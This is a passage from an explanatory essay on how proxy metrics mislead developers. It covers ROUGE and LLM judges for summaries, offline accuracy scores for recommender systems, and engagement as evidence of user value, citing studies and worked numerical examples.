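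The experts had a background in summarisation research, as is usual in this field, but even they were not the intended users. Dai and colleagues argue that the errors such people look for may not be the ones that matter to readers. They add that a summary of a doctor-patient conversation should meet a different standard of comprehensibility depending on whether the doctor or the patient will read it. Raters have also given the bullet points in CNN/DailyMail low marks for coherence, though bullet points may be fine on a news website.

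Coverage seems easier to rate objectively. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, split each reference summary into short facts and asked crowd workers which facts they could infer from a system's summary. One reference, about a football match, produced 13 facts, and a system's summary contained seven of them. Paraphrases count under this method, so the summary "people older than 70 did not gain from treatment" would get credit for covering the trial's main finding.

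But every fact counted equally, so leaving out that Bayern Munich had reached the semi-finals lowered a summary's score as much as leaving out that a player had used a megaphone during the celebrations. Adding a false statement that was not on the list did not lower the score. The original version of this method gave more weight to facts that appeared in several references, which wasn't possible with only one reference.

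A single overall rating can hide differences in what summaries do well. Liu and colleagues asked people to rate summaries for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and to rank them overall. The human-written summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. A team that selected for coherence would have chosen the models' summaries, even though raters preferred the human ones overall in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The raters might not have preferred the human summaries if they had cared more about readability.

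### LLM judges

An LLM judge can apply any criterion that a developer can describe. Haldar and colleagues gave the judge a definition of one quality (such as coherence), a description of each score from 1 to 5, the summary and usually the source article. They then averaged the five scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and rounded the result to a whole number. Other developers show the judge two summaries and ask which is better.

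This improves on counting words, because a capable judge with access to the article should detect that the false trial summary reverses the finding and accept the true paraphrase.

Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well two mid-sized judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with the SummEval experts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. It was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

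The fluency result may simply be due to missing capital letters. The judges' prompt required a fluent summary to have no formatting problems, and all of the SummEval summaries are in lower case. Human experts could ignore this because it was the same in every summary, but the judges may have marked the summaries down for it.

A low agreement score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't distinguish good writing from bad, because the judges' internal signals contained better information than their ratings. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' fluency ratings from a few dozen of these signals in each model, and it reached an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. However, the classifier learned from the experts' ratings, which an ordinary judge doesn't have.

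#### Length and position

Length affects LLM judges too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then asked four LLM judges to compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models rewrote each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57%.

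A preference for longer summaries can be justified, since 14 extra words can hold another useful fact. Zarei and colleagues did not collect human preferences, so they can't say how many of the longer summaries were actually better. But for a doctor with 30 seconds to read, optimising for a score that favours longer summaries could make the system worse.

Order is a clearer case, because swapping two summaries can't change which is better. When the judges had to choose a winner, they reversed their verdict after a swap on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. These pairs were hard to rank because they were very similar in length and content, but development teams often have to compare variants that are just as similar.

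Letting the judges declare a tie, and making them consider each criterion before deciding, cut the disagreements caused by order by 44% to 65%. The judges in this study were small or somewhat dated models, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

#### Preferring machine-written summaries

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) warned that a score based on a text-generating model will favour output from similar models, even over better human writing. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported results that fit this warning. They asked nine small models, most with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, to choose between a human summary and a machine summary of about 100 words. The models rarely chose the human one, and nearly all of them favoured the machine summary more strongly when the two texts shared fewer words.

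The judges may have been right in some cases. Fang and colleagues did not ask people to compare the same pairs, and about half of the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, where Goyal and colleagues had already found problems with the references. A preference also naturally weakens as two summaries become more alike.

Liu and colleagues got the opposite result with much larger judges. They used their five models to rank the summaries, excluding each model's judgements of its own work. The judges ranked the human summary above the model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons, much as the human raters had. Model judges therefore don't always prefer machine writing. The two studies used different judges and different collections, so it isn't clear which explains the difference in results.

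### What doctors and lawyers need

Someone still has to specify what an LLM judge should look for. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical documents, uses a judging prompt with four criteria: invented content, factual consistency, coherence, and completeness, which it defines as coverage of "core clinical information". The criteria don't specify who will read the summary or what they have to decide, so the judge has to score completeness without a definition of which information is core. A doctor coming on shift and a billing clerk would disagree about that.

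*DistillNote* (2025) added "clinical actionability", or how well a summary supports medical decisions, which is closer to what the summaries are for. Two clinicians also compared summaries of 18 admission notes on the same criteria as the judge. But the judge and the clinicians were still giving opinions about whether a summary would help.

Evidence on how well LLM judges match doctors is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues that found high agreement on clinical summaries. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges helped only a little. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), reports that some judges of clinical summaries were poor at spotting invented facts and repetition,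 and in some cases agreed with experts less than BERTScore did.

These findings can all be true if judges are good at some criteria and bad at others. A doctor then couldn't rely on a high average if the judge was bad at detecting invented facts. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which would reveal such a weakness.

The scoring criteria may omit some of what specialists value. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared specialists with AI systems at summarising medical research. The evaluation covered correctness, completeness, conciseness and clinical usefulness, and also asked for preferences and written comments. Standard quantitative metrics did not fully capture the experts' preferences, and the experts' comments identified strengths and weaknesses that common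 metrics had missed. The researchers had also seen clinicians disagree a lot in earlier work, so there may be no single clinical view for a metric to match.

A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, and a lawyer who relies on a summary of it has to be able to find the original words. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) lists this traceability, along with factual accuracy, among the qualities that ROUGE and similar scores fail to capture. A summary without page references could use the same sentences as one with them, but the lawyer couldn't check a quotation as quickly. The paper describes newer methods that check whether particular facts are present and whether a citation supports each claim.

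LLM judges have had uneven results in law as well. For summaries of Indian consumer cases, *Nyay-Darpan* (2025) reports correlations of 0.43 to 0.52 between an LLM judge and human evaluators on four criteria, including accuracy and oversimplification. These correlations are moderate, so the judge and the humans could still disagree about many individual cases. *BriefMe* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a small study of legal argument summaries, which collected grades for the ratings themselves. The LLM judge's ratings received an average grade of 4.6, while the grades for the human assessors' ratings ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. An LLM judge with detailed instructions for a specific legal task may be more reliable than a single expert.

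### Are the scores good enough on average?

A defender of ROUGE could accept that it scores individual summaries wrongly, but argue that a development team has to choose between systems, and that errors on single articles may cancel out over thousands of them. The average score would then be a good guide to which system is better, even though nobody should trust the score for one sentence about a drug trial.

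This defence depends on the difference between two ways of measuring agreement with human ratings:

- **System-level agreement:** average each system's scores over all the documents, do the same with its human ratings, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages.
- **Summary-level agreement:** for each document, calculate the correlation between the scores and the human ratings of the different systems' summaries, then average these correlations over all the documents.

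System-level agreement can be high even when summary-level agreement is low. Suppose a score is higher for the better system's summary on only 55% of articles, and its errors are independent across articles. A developer who compared two systems on one article would choose the wrong system 45% of the time, but counting which system scored higher more often over 1,000 articles would identify the better one more than 99% of the time.

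There is evidence for the defence. Bhandari and colleagues collected human coverage ratings for 25 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and found that ROUGE-2 ranked the systems better than seven other scores, including BERTScore. However, the human raters checked for facts taken from the same reference that ROUGE uses. A system that included useful information from the article that was missing from the reference would get no credit on either measure, so the method may make ROUGE look better than it is.

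Averaging also removes only errors that go in different directions. A score that penalises paraphrase will consistently penalise a system that paraphrases well. GPT-3's low ROUGE scores came from 500 articles per collection, and using more articles would not have raised them.

#### When systems are close

The defence of ROUGE is weakest for the small differences that developers usually deal with. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed recent papers and found an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. But researchers had been testing ROUGE on systems that often differed by 5 points or more, which are much easier to rank.

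Deutsch and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human ratings, first for all pairs of systems and then only for pairs within 0.5 points of each other. They used the SummEval relevance ratings for 16 systems and Bhandari and colleagues' coverage ratings for 25.

| Human ratings | Tau, all pairs | Pairs in the same order | Tau, within 0.5 points | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
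| SummEval | 0.45 | about 73% | 0.08 | about 54% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 0.73 | about 87% | 0.0 | about 50% |

For a typical published improvement, ROUGE was about as informative as a coin toss. BERTScore did better on SummEval, but its tau also fell, from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

These estimates are rough because the closest fifth of the SummEval pairs is only 24 pairs, and the human ratings are unreliable when two systems are nearly equal. Deutsch and colleagues also think that steady gains in ROUGE over several years probably did lead to better systems, even if many of the individual gains were not real. That is plausible, but it is an inefficient way to make progress, since at 54% accuracy a team would expect to get about 11 of 20 choices between close variants right.

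A correct ranking by average quality could still hide a serious problem for individual readers. Suppose a new version of the trial summariser gains 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 by matching the references' wording slightly better. In 2% of its summaries, however, it now changes one of the nine words in a way that reverses the finding, so doctors read the opposite of what the trial found. Those errors lower its score by 0.02 × 1/9, or about 0.2 points out of 100. The new version still scores about 0.3 points higher than the old one, so the team releases it.

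## What accuracy on past data rewards in recommendation

Developers test recommender systems by comparing the recommendations with what people actually did, such as the films they rated or the products they bought. Unlike tests that use reference summaries, this doesn't depend on how well someone wrote the reference. But people choose from what a site shows them, and a recommender's job is often to change what they choose. Even an accurate record of past choices can therefore be a poor guide to which recommendations would help.

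### Predicting ratings

When the held-out data are star ratings, developers usually score a model's predictions by root mean squared error, or RMSE. They take the difference between each prediction and the hidden rating, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √(sum of (predicted − actual)² ÷ number of hidden ratings)

A lower RMSE is better. In this invented example, two models predict how one viewer rated four films.

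| Film | Hidden rating | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Comedy | 4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Western | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Musical | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **RMSE** | | **0.39** | **0.90** |

The first model's error is less than half the second's, but it would recommend the comedy ahead of the thriller. The second model puts all four films in the right order. Its errors are on the western and the musical, which would be at the bottom of the list anyway.

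RMSE became famous through the Netflix Prize. In 2006, when Netflix mainly rented out DVDs by post, it offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its members' ratings with an RMSE 10% lower than its own system's. A team won in 2009. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company relied heavily on predicted ratings in its DVD days, partly because a rating was the main sign that a member had watched a disc.

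In 2015 Netflix still used algorithms from the competition to predict ratings, but a predicted rating was now just one of several facts the site could display beside a title. Netflix now streamed its films, so it knew what members watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations they had passed over. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that the company had found much better ways to help people choose than focusing on videos with a high predicted rating. Xavier Amatriain and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the Prize had reduced recommendation to "a simplified proxy of accurately predicting ratings", in a passage quoted in Manning's *Evaluating and testing your recommender*.

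### Scoring a list

Most services show people a list of suggestions rather than predicted ratings, and people read only the top of the list. Netflix's consumer research suggested that a typical member loses interest after looking at 10 to 20 titles over 60 to 90 seconds. Researchers have therefore largely moved from RMSE to scores calculated from only the first *k* items on the list.

Recall@*k* is the share of the hidden items that appear among the first *k* recommendations. Suppose a developer hides a week of data in which a viewer watched three films. Using only earlier data, the recommender suggests five films, including two of those three, in second and fifth place. Recall@5 is 2/3, or about 0.67.

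NDCG@*k*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also considers the position of each hit. A hit in position *r* earns 1/log₂(*r* + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third, 0.43 for fourth and 0.39 for fifth. The developer adds up the points and divides by the highest total possible. In the example, the two hits earn 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02 points. A perfect list would have all three films at the top and earn 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 1.02/2.13, or 0.48. If the same two films had been first and second, NDCG@5 would have been 0.77, but recall would still have been 0.67. When the records contain ratings, developers can also give more points for films that the viewer rated highly.

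These scores suit a list better than RMSE does. But they still treat the recorded behaviour as a complete set of right answers, so optimising for them can mean optimising for the wrong task in three ways.

### Popular items

People can only click on what they come across. Suppose a news site shows story X to 9,000 visitors and story Y to 90, and 30% of the people who see each story click on it. The site records 2,700 clicks on X and 27 on Y. A recommender that always suggests X will score about 100 times as many hits on these records as one that always suggests Y, although visitors like the two stories equally.

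Many items are popular because people like them, but an item's click count also depends on how often the site showed it.

The site's existing recommender has usually decided much of what people saw. At Netflix in 2015, recommendations influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours that members streamed, and search accounted for the rest. When Netflix tested a new algorithm on records of that viewing, it was largely testing how well the algorithm matched choices that the old one had shaped. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say a major drawback of offline experiments is that they assume members would have played the same videos whatever the site recommended. An algorithm that makes very different recommendations is therefore unlikely to beat the existing one offline, even if members would prefer it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt suggest considering how much the recommendations differ when interpreting a score,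 but they were unsure how to measure that difference usefully.

Judging a recommender by its accuracy on past data favours small adjustments to the current system. A bold change can score worse in every offline comparison only because users have not had a chance to respond to it.

### Good items that nobody saw

Most datasets record only a tiny part of what people might like. MovieLens 32M, a standard collection of film ratings, has about 201,000 users and 88,000 films, but its 32 million ratings cover just 0.18% of the possible user-film pairs. Otero and Parapar (2026) explain in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that researchers commonly treat an item as irrelevant if the hidden data contain no response to it from the user, who may never have heard of it.

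Suppose the hidden data contain two films that a viewer liked. One recommender suggests ten other films that the viewer would love but has never come across, and its recall is 0. Another suggests one of the two hidden films and nine that the viewer would hate, and its recall is 0.5.

Parajuli and colleagues compared offline rankings with rankings based on fuller records of what users like. The highest tau on MovieLens was 0.43, for lists of 100 films, and few people read that far. The target the researchers considered most practical was placing films that users were very interested in among the first ten. For that target, tau was at most 0.29, which means the two rankings agreed on no more than about 65% of pairs.

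Relying on offline tests would have left a team with a worse system, but not a disastrous one. The top configuration in the offline test that agreed best with this target was third best on the fuller data, with an NDCG of 0.242. The best configuration on the fuller data scored 0.323 but came 40th out of 97 offline. It came only 23rd even in the offline test most favourable to it, so a team would probably have discarded it before any user tried it.

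Every tau was negative on KuaiRec, the dataset from the video app Kuaishou. None of the five configurations that did best on the fuller data ranked higher than 17th offline. The top two had an NDCG of about 0.67 on the fuller data, but very close to 0 in the offline test that agreed best with it.

A gap that large suggests a specific mismatch between those models and the data, rather than a general problem with video apps. One possible mismatch is the use of viewing proportions as ratings, which may have hurt models built for real ratings. KuaiRec also has fewer users than MovieLens, which may make its results less stable.

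The MovieLens result may be too favourable for a different reason. The researchers think that choosing the films to be judged from algorithms' suggestions, and filtering the data, may have emphasised popular films. If so, the fuller data share some of the bias they were meant to reveal.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

A recommender can predict someone's behaviour correctly without changing it. Suppose a shop can recommend only one of two items to each shopper.

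| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying it without a recommendation | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance of buying it with a recommendation | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Purchases added per 1,000 shoppers | 20 | 100 |

In records from before the shop made any recommendations, 600 of every 1,000 shoppers bought product A and 50 bought product B. A team that selects for accuracy will recommend A, because predicting a purchase of A is right 12 times as often as predicting one of B. But recommending B would add five times as many purchases as recommending A.

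The team could make the same mistake with live data. If it counts only sales of the recommended item, A wins again, by 620 to 150. It has to count all purchases. If recommending one item doesn't affect sales of the other, 1,000 shoppers who see A recommended will buy 620 of A and 50 of B, for a total of 670 items. With B recommended, 1,000 shoppers will buy 600 of A and 150 of B, for a total of 750.

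Jannach and Bauer, citing a 2008 paper by Bodapati, argue that even if an online shop is certain a customer will like an item, recommending it can waste the opportunity to sell something else. The same applies to news. In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) argue that recommending popular stories is accurate but has little effect, since readers have already seen them elsewhere. They say that if a reader would have opened a story anyway, the visit shouldn't count towards the recommender's impact.

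Netflix has seen a similar effect in live experiments. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that members often watched more videos from the part of the site that Netflix had changed, but did not watch more overall. Some changes had only moved viewing from other parts of the site.

Predicting what people would do anyway is sometimes the right task. Netflix's Continue Watching row puts first the videos that a member seems most likely to resume. Someone halfway through a series will probably return to it with or without the row, but the row saves them from searching for it. A supermarket website that lists a customer's weekly groceries does the same. Accuracy on past data is a reasonable proxy when the purpose is convenience, but if the purpose is discovery or extra sales, a team that optimises for it can end up with recommendations that accomplish almost nothing.

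### What happened in live tests

*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of several recommenders for a Swiss news site, both on past data and on the live site. Recommending the most popular stories performed best on past data but worst on the live site. In the live test, context-tree recommenders, which build a profile of each visitor during the visit, raised the click-through rate by up to 35% and increased the length of visits by a factor of 2.5.

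Maksai and colleagues describe a three-week dataset from the same site that helps to explain the reversal. The offline part contains more than 227,000 clicks from visits without a recommender. If a reader opened the day's biggest story from the front page, that click would count as a success for any system that would have recommended the story, but on the live site the reader already knew about it. The live part contains 168,000 clicks, split almost equally among a context-tree recommender, the most popular stories and stories chosen at random. If this was the same live test, recommending the most popular stories did worse than picking stories at random.

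Maksai and colleagues also tried to predict changes in the click-through rate from offline scores, using data from swissinfo.ch, Yahoo and the French news site *Le Point*. On two of the three sites, predictions based on accuracy alone were worse than assuming that the rate never changed. Predictions improved on all three when the researchers added measures of how varied the recommendations were, how much of the catalogue they covered, and whether they were both useful and unexpected. However, the researchers needed live data to work out how much weight to give each measure, and the weights differed between sites and algorithms, so they found no universal formula.

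A newer experiment at TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster, is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild* (Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared two models for recommending three videos at the end of a film or series. One used the viewer's long-term tastes. The other also gave heavy weight to what people usually watch after the video that just finished. The offline score, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 point if the video the viewer watched next is first on the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and nothing otherwise.

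| | Long-term tastes only | Long-term tastes and last video |
|---|---|---|
| Offline mean reciprocal rank | 0.0049 | 0.2019 |
| Live click-through rate | 1.73% | 1.65% |
| Clicks after which the viewer watched at least half the video | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Videos watched at least halfway, per 10,000 displays | 42 | 44 |

The second model was about 41 times better offline. On the live site it received slightly fewer clicks, but viewers watched more of what they clicked on. In the last row, which combines the two effects, the second model is about 5% better. TV 2 cares more about viewing than clicks, so the model that scored higher offline was the right one for its purposes, but the offline test greatly exaggerated the difference. These results don't show whether clicks or viewing time better reflects what people want.

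Popularity probably explains much of the exaggeration. In the data, 25 titles accounted for more than half of viewing time, and the second model recommended popular titles far more often in the offline test. The first model tends to suggest lesser-known titles, so it was unlikely to match what people had already watched.

Netflix's experience covers many more tests, though Gomez-Uribe and Hunt don't publish the individual results. In a typical offline experiment, engineers might train 100 variants of an algorithm on data ending two days earlier, then check how highly each ranked the videos that members had played since. Netflix then ran the best variants in live tests lasting two to six months and compared viewing and cancellations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say Netflix relied heavily on the offline results for lack of a better option, but did not find them "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes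 as we would like".

One of their examples shows that popularity is not always a problem. Netflix tested two lists of videos similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. One list seemed more relevant and included the original British version of the series. The other gave more weight to popularity and won the live test. Netflix also found that its main ranking algorithm worked better when it gave popularity considerable weight. Unlike a front-page news story, a popular series may still be new to a particular member.

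Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which offline results matched tests with users and seven in which they did not. These counts aren't a fair estimate of how often offline tests fail, because two of the seven concern swissinfo.ch and researchers may be more likely to write about a surprising mismatch. There are also recent successes. For example, in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025), Wilm and Normann found offline metrics that tracked clicks and sales in a live experiment at the German retailer OTTO.

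### Repairs to the offline test

Researchers have proposed several ways to make offline tests more realistic. The table compares four of them on the three problems.

| Repair | Too much credit for popular items | Good unseen items count as mistakes | Credit for what would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity penalty | Reduces it | Does not help | Helps only indirectly |
| Sampled candidates | Can reduce it | Reduces it | Does not help |
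| Preferences inferred by a language model | Depends on the catalogue | Reduces it if the inferences are right | Does not help |
| Weighting by exposure | Corrects it if the site knows what it showed | Corrects it for items the site sometimes showed | Helps only with data on people who did not see the item |

#### Popularity penalties

A developer can give less credit for correctly predicting a popular item. In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) multiply each hit, or correct prediction, by *p*^(−β), where *p* is the item's relative popularity and β sets how strong the penalty is. With β = 0, all hits count equally. With β = 0.3, a hit on an item a hundredth as popular counts about four times as much, and with β = 1 it counts 100 times as much. They also change the test so that the recommender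 predicts each action only from the same user's earlier actions, whereas in the ordinary version it uses all the user's other actions, including later ones.

The new score was checked on five live services: a video streaming site and online sellers of alcohol, pet supplies, clothing and African goods. Each service ran five versions of an algorithm for 18 days. Choosing the version with the highest ordinary recall gave the best live result 12.86% of the time, worse than the 20% expected from choosing at random. Choosing by the new score did so 34.29% of the time at its best setting, β = 0.3. Stronger penalties did not always improve the result.

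This is encouraging but weak evidence. The percentages match 9 and 24 correct choices out of 70, apparently one for each combination of the five services and 14 list lengths. Choices for the same service use the same live results, so they are far from independent. The researchers also tried 21 values of β and reported the best, so the score would probably be lower on a sixth service. Even the best β still gave the wrong choice about two times in three.

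The penalty reduces credit for bestsellers that most people would have found without help, but it doesn't account for a particular customer's habits. A recommender could still earn a lot of credit for suggesting an obscure brand of coffee that the customer already buys every week. The live measure in the experiment has this weakness too, because it counted a recommendation as successful if the user interacted with the item within ten minutes, whether or not the recommendation was the reason.

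#### Sampled candidates

A recommender can rank the hidden items against a random sample instead of the whole catalogue. With 1,000 films drawn evenly from the 88,000 in MovieLens, each film has about a 1% chance of being included. If a viewer would love 100 films they have never seen, only about one of them will be in the sample, where it could outrank a hidden film and be counted as a mistake.

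But an even sample mostly contains obscure films, so a system can still do well by ranking popular films first. Some researchers therefore sample popular films more often, so that a system has to distinguish the popular films this viewer watched from the ones they didn't.

In Parajuli and colleagues' experiment on MovieLens, sampling by popularity helped slightly with lists of ten, raising the highest tau from 0.26 with the full catalogue to 0.29. With lists of 100 and otherwise identical settings, sampling lowered tau from 0.43 with the full catalogue to 0.36 with an even sample and 0.18 with a sample weighted by popularity. No form of sampling made tau positive on KuaiRec. Parajuli and colleagues mostly agree with earlier advice to avoid sampling, and they found no single design that worked best for every target.

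#### Preferences inferred by a language model

Otero and Parapar used a language model to fill in missing preferences. The model reads a user's past ratings and writes a short description of their tastes, with instructions for judging new films. It then uses the description to rate films the user has not rated. To keep the cost down, it rates only films near the top of at least one recommender's list.

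The researchers first tested the model, Llama 4 Scout, on films that 500 users had already rated. Its ratings were off by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 points, depending on the dataset and the information in the prompt. On MovieLens, the errors mostly cancelled out when the researchers ranked 31 recommenders. Rankings based on the model's ratings closely matched those based on the users' own, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92.

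Filling in the missing ratings changed the ranking more, as intended. To check whether the scores still favoured recommenders that suggest popular films, the researchers calculated tau between the recommenders' scores and the average popularity of their suggestions. When the model had both the description and the user's past ratings, this tau fell by about 0.20. With the past ratings alone, it fell for NDCG but rose slightly for the other score. The researchers suspect that a list of well-known titles may prompt the model to favour other well-known titles.

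On Goodbooks, a collection limited to 10,000 popular books, the link between NDCG and popularity instead became stronger with every version of the prompt. Filling the gaps mostly added positive ratings for books that were already popular, because the catalogue had few others.

A weaker link with popularity doesn't prove that a ranking is better, as the *House of Cards* test illustrates. Otero and Parapar did not compare their new rankings with a live experiment. The most important step in their method, inferring what people think of films they have not rated, is also the hardest to check, because the accuracy test used films that people had chosen to watch and rate. Even perfect inferences would show only what a user likes, not what a recommendation would change.

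#### Weighting by exposure

If a site records how likely it was to show each item, a developer can divide each item's clicks by that probability. In the earlier example, the site showed story X to 90% of visitors and story Y to 0.9%. The 2,700 clicks on X become 2,700/0.9 = 3,000, and the 27 clicks on Y become 27/0.009 = 3,000. The stories now score the same, which is correct because visitors who saw them clicked on them at the same rate.

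This calculation works only if the probabilities are correct and the people who saw each story are typical of visitors in general. It can't evaluate items the site never showed, because there are no clicks to adjust, and it is unreliable for items the site rarely showed. Each click on Y counts as 111, so three extra clicks would raise Y's estimate by more than 300. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite 2024 research that found this method gives unbiased results only for certain scores in certain settings.

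A simpler version uses records from a period when the site recommended items at random. The developer keeps only the records where the random choice matched what the new algorithm would have recommended, and counts the clicks on those. Maksai and colleagues tried this with the swissinfo.ch data. With about 200 stories to choose from, only 266 of 55,587 records matched, but the estimated click-through rate followed the real one fairly well.

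However, the site recommended three stories at a time, and 200 stories allow about 8 million ordered lists of three, so almost no random list would match the algorithm's. The researchers tried evaluating only the third story, but the estimates had little relation to the real click-through rate because clicks on the third story depend on the first two.

Random recommendations can also show what people would have done anyway, if the site records what people do when they are not shown an item. The shop in the earlier example could recommend each item to one random group of shoppers but not to another, then compare the share of each group that bought it. The shop would need about 150 shoppers per group, by the textbook rule for live experiments, to detect the effect of recommending B, which raises purchases from 5% to 15%. It would need about 9,500 per group to detect the rise from 60% to 62%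 for A. A shop with thousands of products is unlikely to have enough customers to test each one, so it would have to estimate many of the effects from similar products.

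## Clicks, watch time and approval as evidence of what people want

Even if a shop could measure exactly which purchases its recommendations caused, it would still have to assume that those purchases were good for the buyers. Companies make the same assumption about engagement, which is users' recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. If the assumption is wrong, a model could predict everyone's behaviour perfectly and still recommend the wrong things.

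The argument from behaviour to value has three premises:

1. People act on what they value.
2. The log records their acts in a way that shows what they valued.
3. More of the recorded act means more value.

Economists call the general idea revealed preference, and it is often sound. Someone who buys the same coffee every week probably likes it. But any one of the premises can fail on its own, and the remedy depends on which one has failed.

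### Acting against one's own preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had been eating salad, the host would probably be right to refill the bowl.

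Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine how a visit to an app goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead, which each item costs them.
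- *q* is the probability, after each item, that System 2 is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to see one more, whatever System 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While System 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average out of impulse, and loses *W* on each. Adding the two parts gives:

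- average items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average net value per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, System 2 decides not to open the app. The table applies these formulas to an invented app with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the app | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
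| Holds interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 6 |
| Moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The version that holds interest longer and the moreish version both lengthen the average visit from five items to six. The first makes the visit more valuable and the second makes it less so, but a developer who sees only visit length can't tell them apart. If the developer keeps making the app more moreish, visits grow to almost ten items, and then the user abruptly quits.

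Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* in the original app rises by 0.8*p*. The net value of a visit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero by the time *p* reaches about 0.9. Visits get longer the whole way, up to nearly 14 items, so engagement is a good guide to value over only part of that range.

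The company's sole aim in this model is to make its users happy, and it goes wrong only because it judges their happiness by their behaviour.

The model treats System 2's preferences as the real ones, which is a value judgement, since a person who feels guilty about an hour of silly videos may be wrong to think the hour was wasted. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth, but someone who always expects to stop after five items could keep coming back to an app that makes them worse off.

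A model can show only that engagement and value could diverge. As evidence that they do, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter (now X) showed people with what they said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

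In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it and answered questions about its tone and politics.

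The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones. Researchers conventionally call a difference of about 0.2 small and one of about 0.5 medium.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
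| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |

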